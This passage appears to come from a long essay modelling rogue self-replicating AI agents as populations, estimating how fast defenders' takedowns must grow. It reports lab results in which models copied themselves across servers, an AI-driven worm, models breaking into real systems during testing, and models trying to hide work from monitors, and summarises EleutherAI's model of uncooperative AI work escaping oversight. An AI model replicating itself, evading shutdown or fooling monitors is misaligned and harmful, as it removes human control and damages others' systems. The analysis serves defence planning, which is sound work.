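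Defenders who respond well may hide the early signs of failure. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues point out in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* that gradual damage to systems that constantly correct themselves, such as aircraft, tends to go unnoticed until a small disturbance makes them unstable. If defenders hold a population at 500 by hiring more staff whenever it rises, the population will look stable until they have no more staff to add, so the effort they need is a better warning than the number of agents.

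Ecology may offer other indicators. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Complexity*) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and presents them as an illustration of the approach. Experience with malaria and COVID-19 suggests that an indicator can be sound in theory and still need a lot of testing on real data before anyone should rely on it.

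### A routine for defenders

Defenders could keep five records, updated every week.

| Record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Agents found by the unchanged detector, by AI model | Net growth, and whether one type is growing faster |
| Agents known to have come from outside | Reseeding |
| Decoys planted and found | Removal rate |
| Takedowns, staff hours and computing power | Effectiveness |
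| Known cases waiting for action | Whether the team is overloaded |

Suppose the estimated population falls from 1,000 to 371 over six months, while 120 agents arrive from outside. The population shrank by 629 despite those arrivals, so removals exceeded growth by 629 + 120 = 749. The agents ran for a total of about 3,740 agent-months, so the removal rate exceeded the growth rate by 749/3,740, or 20% a month. Leaving out the arrivals would give 17%.

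If 122 of 200 decoys survived a month over the same period, the removal rate is 49% a month. Growth is then 29%, and the safety margin is 1.7, with a range of 1.5 to 2.1 because of the uncertainty about the decoys. The high estimate of removal gives the low margin because removal exceeds growth by 20 points either way. If removal is really 61%, growth must be 41%.

Defenders should recompute the margin every month, and also whenever a much better model comes out, their tools change, or the backlog starts to grow. They should calculate it separately for each type of agent they can distinguish, because the total can fall while one type is growing.

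The trigger for requesting more effort depends on how long that effort takes to put in place. Suppose new staff and computing power take six months. An average over the past six months lags the current situation by about three months, so the total delay is nine months. If the growth rate doubles every year, it rises by a factor of 1.7 in that time, so defenders should ask for more effort as soon as the low end of the range falls below 1.7. If a single new model could triple the growth rate, the trigger should be at least 3.

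In this example the low end is 1.5, so they should ask now. If they wait for the margin to reach 1 and the low estimate is right, suppression will fail months before help arrives. To restore the margin to 1.7 when the new effort starts, they would need to order about 90% more removal than they have today.

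## Estimating the defence growth needed against rogue AI

Nobody has counted a rogue AI population in the wild, so estimates of the defence needed against one have to draw on laboratory tests, capability benchmarks and security records. These sources contain a fair amount of information on how well agents can copy themselves and how fast AI models improve, but much less on how those improvements affect agents' ability to copy themselves, or how quickly anyone could find and remove the agents.

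### How fast agents could multiply

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a rogue replication threat model in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. A year later, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate tasks that replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights. They found no credible threat yet, but the models completed many of these tasks and were improving rapidly.

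By May 2026 a model could carry out every step of copying itself to other computers in a laboratory. Air and colleagues gave one prompt to an agent in Canada, which broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, is free to download, and in separate tests it produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse.

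In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a program that spreads between computers and uses a language model to work out how to attack each one. The model ran on the hijacked machines themselves, so no AI provider could have cut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 15 trials, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. Because it could read published security warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

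In October, Zhou and Freeman reported Anthropic's tests on cheaper hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though only in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

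The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments do not show self-replication because they were simplified and the controlling model ran on other hardware. This is a good reason not to treat household devices as an existing threat, but a weaker reason to doubt that agents can copy themselves between servers, because the other two experiments tested that directly.

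These results imply very different growth rates. The average step in Air and colleagues' chain took 54 minutes. If every attempt takes that long and a third succeed, the population doubles in about two hours. The worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week or less, so it grew by at least 43% a day. Zhou and Freeman say only that a population on household devices might double in "days", so the table uses an assumed value of four days.

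| Based on | Doubling time | Average lifetime at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues' chain | 2 hours | 2.7 hours |
| The worm trials | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Zhou and Freeman's estimate | 4 days | 6 days |

To shrink the population, defenders would have to find and remove the average agent sooner than the time in the last column.

The two-hour figure is far too short to be a realistic forecast, because it assumes that every agent always has another easy target within reach. If one machine in a hundred were as weak as the test servers, and agents spent as long on each stronger machine as on each weak one, the doubling time would be about eight days.

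Natural losses matter just as much. Infections in the Mozi botnet ended at a rate of 49% a day, slightly faster than the worm multiplied, so a worm with that growth rate would have dwindled on Mozi's devices without any takedowns. But it would probably last longer on servers, which people restart less often than home routers.

### Where new agents would come from

A population needs at least one founder to start growing, and a suppressed population may need a steady supply of new founders to persist. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI models could start small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. Robert Wiblin, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, thinks AI companies will increasingly have to treat this as a practical security problem. David Rein looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic and found several that a model could exploit. He also found that the models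 were remarkably bad at some of the work involved, including keeping secrets from the AIs that monitored them.

Models have also reached outside systems by accident, without trying to escape. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes its statement that the review found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while the prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without access.

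Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. This shouldn't be used as an arrival rate, since nobody has reported that any of the three models left a copy behind, but the number of incidents still depends on the number of runs. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimated how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents grew up to the middle of 2026, and expected the growth to slow. If the number of runs multiplied by 4.6 each year and the chance of an incident per run stayed the same, the number of incidents would also multiply by 4.6 each year. To keep it constant, developers would have to cut the chance per run by 78% a year.

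More capacity also gives rogue agents more machines to take over, which raises the carrying capacity, K. Their population also grows faster if they run into usable machines more often or if the new machines are badly secured.

### How fast growth could speed up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did substantially better than either trend predicted. They succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of their ability. METR's results for general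 software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Rogue agents would probably run on open models, which anyone can download, since no company can switch those off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A constant lag would delay the danger without slowing its growth, but a shrinking lag means the open models are improving faster than the closed ones. If the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in one year, the open models made 14.5 months of progress in 12, so a doubling time of 4.7 months at the frontier would be 3.9 months for them.

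We can estimate population growth from task length by using task length as the measure of capability in the earlier formula for required effort, which has the exponent a. If a is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever task length doubles. If a is 0.5, it rises by 41%, and if a is 0.25, by 19%. The table shows how much defenders would have to multiply their removal rate each year to keep the safety margin constant, and how long a margin of 4 would last if they did not raise the removal rate.

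| Exponent (a) | Yearly factor, 8-month doubling | Yearly factor, 4.7-month doubling | Margin of 4 lasts, 8-month doubling | Margin of 4 lasts, 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 64 months | 38 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 32 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 16 months | 9 months |

In the mildest case, defenders need to increase removal by 30% each year, which a well-funded programme might manage for a long time. In the most severe case, they need to increase it almost sixfold each year, or about 200-fold over three years.

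Nobody has measured the exponent *a* for self-replicating agents, and these three values are only examples. Air and colleagues' results allow a very rough check. The success rate of the Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, a factor of about 14. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown by a factor of 3.8 over the same period, which implies an exponent of about 2. But the 6% comes from only two successes in 36 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, and that uncertainty alone allows exponents from about 1 to 3.

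An exponent of 2 is higher than any in the table, but it can't last, because a success rate of 81% can rise by less than a quarter of its current value before it reaches 100%. If the exponent is high at first and falls later, the most dangerous period is the first year or two after agents become able to sustain themselves, when defenders would also have the least experience.

A defender whose budget changes once a year needs a safety margin at least as large as the yearly factor. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and an exponent of 1, a programme that begins the year with a margin of 5 loses control before the next budget. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out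 of date in months.

### How fast defence could grow

Defence can grow because defenders spend more or because they get more from each dollar. The market research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, 12.5% more than the year before. This commercial forecast covers everything from passwords to firewalls, so it is a poor guide to spending against rogue agents. The forecast growth, a factor of 1.125, is below every yearly factor in the table.

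Spending on one threat can grow much faster than total security spending, at least for a while. Suppose defenders began by spending a thousandth of the total, $240 million a year, on removing rogue agents. If that spending had to grow 2.4-fold each year while the total grew by 12.5%, it would take up the whole security budget after nine years. If it had to grow 5.9-fold each year, it would do so after just over four. Defenders are therefore likely to run short of trained staff, access to other people's machines or time to fix them before they run out of money.

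In a March 2026 interview, three prominent security experts said that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Later figures support this view. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and 4,866 more had been reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been repaired. Some of the rest were recent, so the share should rise, but a backlog of that size suggests that repair is closer to a fixed catch than to fixed effort.

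Unrepaired flaws matter more when attackers can read the public warnings about them, as the worm did. Publishing flaws faster than users install the fixes could therefore raise the growth rate for a time.

The second way to improve defence is to use better AI, which the exponent b in the earlier formula describes. If twice the effort gives twice the removal and task length doubles every 4.7 months, defenders have to multiply their effort each year by the following factors.

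| Exponent for growth (a) | Effectiveness does not improve (b = 0) | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

A budget that grows by 12.5% a year is enough if the gap between a and b is less than about 0.07. If the gap is larger, the budget eventually falls short. Starting from a margin of 4, this takes about 51 months with a gap of 0.25, 22 months with a gap of 0.5, and 10 months with a gap of 1.

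Nobody has measured b either. Judging by the ledger, it seems higher for finding flaws than for repairing them, and removing a rogue agent involves both kinds of work. An AI system might find a suspicious process in seconds, but somebody with authority over the machine still has to shut it down, and that person may be asleep, on holiday or unaware that the machine exists. If this last step takes two days however good the software is, no improvement in AI can bring an agent's average lifetime below that. At the worm's growth rate, defenders would then have a third of a day for everything else.

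### EleutherAI's model of control inside AI companies

The closest published model of this kind of race comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. It covers AI systems that build the next generation of AI, rather than agents loose on the internet. The model divides their work into a cooperative pool, which helps humans oversee later systems, and an uncooperative pool, which makes later systems harder to oversee. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* explains the model without equations.

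Uncooperative work has two sources. It can propagate itself, for example when a model shapes the training of its successor, and cooperative work can produce it by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find and fix a share O of it. If C and U are the current shares of cooperative and uncooperative work, L is the leakage rate, and k is how well uncooperative work propagates compared with cooperative work, then once human labour has become negligible the amount of new uncooperative work is

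(1 − O) × (LC + kU).

Suitable illustrative values are 6% for L, 1 for k and 20% for O. If a quarter of the work is uncooperative, the amount of uncooperative new work is 0.8 × (0.06 × 0.75 + 0.25), or 23.6%. The total also shrinks a little, because fixing misbehaviour sometimes means throwing work away. The uncooperative share of new work is therefore close to 25% and hardly changes from one generation to the next.

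Leakage corresponds to reseeding in a population, and O corresponds to removal. With k at 1 and no leakage, the uncooperative pool would shrink whenever developers fixed anything. Leakage sustains the pool, and propagation multiplies what leaks. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, leakage alone would produce a pool of at most about 5%, but with propagation the pool settles at about 25%.

O changes over time. Humans and cooperative AI build tools for finding misbehaviour, uncooperative AI develops ways to evade them, and AI work becomes harder to inspect as it expands, even if nobody is hiding anything. Monitoring therefore has to grow to remain as effective, just as takedown effort has to grow when agents improve.

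EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk. Starting from 5%, the central path passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. Developers could keep the share below 10% by monitoring about three times as much or by fixing known problems about six times as fast. Fixing needs the larger increase because it works only on misbehaviour that somebody has already found. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8%. Isolating people only after they show symptoms has the same limit, and so would takedown teams. Once those teams remove every agent they know about within hours, adding staff achieves very little, and the money is better spent on detection.

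The 25% figure depends heavily on weak estimates. Halving the leakage rate brings the pool below 10%, while slightly worse assumptions lead to a complete takeover. EleutherAI also assumes that all the misbehaviour developers see today can propagate itself, which it says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it can, the pool ends up at about 1.5%. The uncooperative share stayed acceptably low in 35% of the futures EleutherAI sampled from its range of estimates.

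Visible misbehaviour gives some indication of which path AI development is on. If developers observe no more of it than today by the time AI contributes as much as humans, the chance of a good outcome in the model rises from 35% to 60%. If they observe more, it falls to 29%. But for every good path in the sample, there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's. EleutherAI therefore recommends keeping old models and retesting them with newer tools to find out how much the original tests missed. Defenders could likewise recheck stored network records with newer detectors to find out how many rogue agents last year's detectors missed.

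We can't apply the threefold and sixfold figures to rogue agents online. Inside a company, developers control the hardware and can retrain a model that misbehaves, whereas online defenders can only take an agent down and may have to ask permission first. But a company can't simply remove all the AI that might be uncooperative, because it relies on the same models for its work.

### Objections to the estimate

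Task length measures skill, not how fast agents multiply. AISI warns that its results do not show how well these abilities will work against defended real-world systems. Its simulated networks have no active defenders, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or longer. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what models can do. The exponent a is meant to account for these differences, but a single exponent may be the wrong form. If agents find targets too slowly to replace their natural losses, r is negative, and a small improvement in skill can make it positive. No power of task length can describe that change of sign. The table is therefore more useful for a population that can already sustain itself than for predicting when one will appear.

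Researchers could replace the guess with a measurement by running the same self-replication test, with targets of varying difficulty, on every new model. Company policies now give them less reason to run one. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy once treated autonomous replication as an ability that required stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not delay a release.

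Hardware limits growth too. The models that can currently replicate from start to finish are mostly too large for a television box, and owners of expensive AI chips have good reason to notice unauthorised use. This is probably the best argument that growth will stay slow for now, but it gets weaker as small models improve. The free models are also already cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Cheap computing power lets an agent that pays for its own survive on a smaller income.

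Defenders have access to stronger models than rogue agents are likely to use. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets defenders' models handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If b is 0.5, this makes each unit of effort 34% to 68% more effective than it would be with the free models. However, a constant lead raises the margin only once, and defenders lose the advantage if they take six months to put a new model to work. The lead is more valuable for giving defenders a few months to find and fix flaws before the next free model can exploit them.

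A large population should be easier to notice than a small one. If the removal rate rises with the number of agents, a failure would end at a moderate endemic level rather than in a break-out. But defenders could notice a population without being able to find its members. Agents could work in dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different methods and accounts, so discovering one group would reveal little about the rest. Mozi, for example, outlived the attempt to shut it down. I expect a large population to help defenders most by increasing public support and budgets, which arrive late.

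A more hopeful objection is that defenders don't have to rely on removal. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), experts argue that familiar security measures can largely control the risks from AI. The worm trials partly support them, because dividing a network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing fixes all still block the worm's routes.

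Such measures give defenders time by lowering the birth rate. Each time defenders halve the growth rate, they gain the time it takes that rate to double again, which is the doubling time of task length divided by a. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, they gain 19 months if a is 0.25, 9 months if a is 0.5, and less than 5 months if a is 1. With births at 60% a month and natural losses at 10%, a 42% cut in births is enough to halve the growth rate.

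Reducing arrivals shrinks a suppressed population, but only delays the rise of one that already grows faster than defenders remove it. Careful testing environments and better control of new models, which reduce arrivals, are therefore most useful while removal still outpaces reproduction. After that, defenders need to slow the agents' reproduction or remove them faster.
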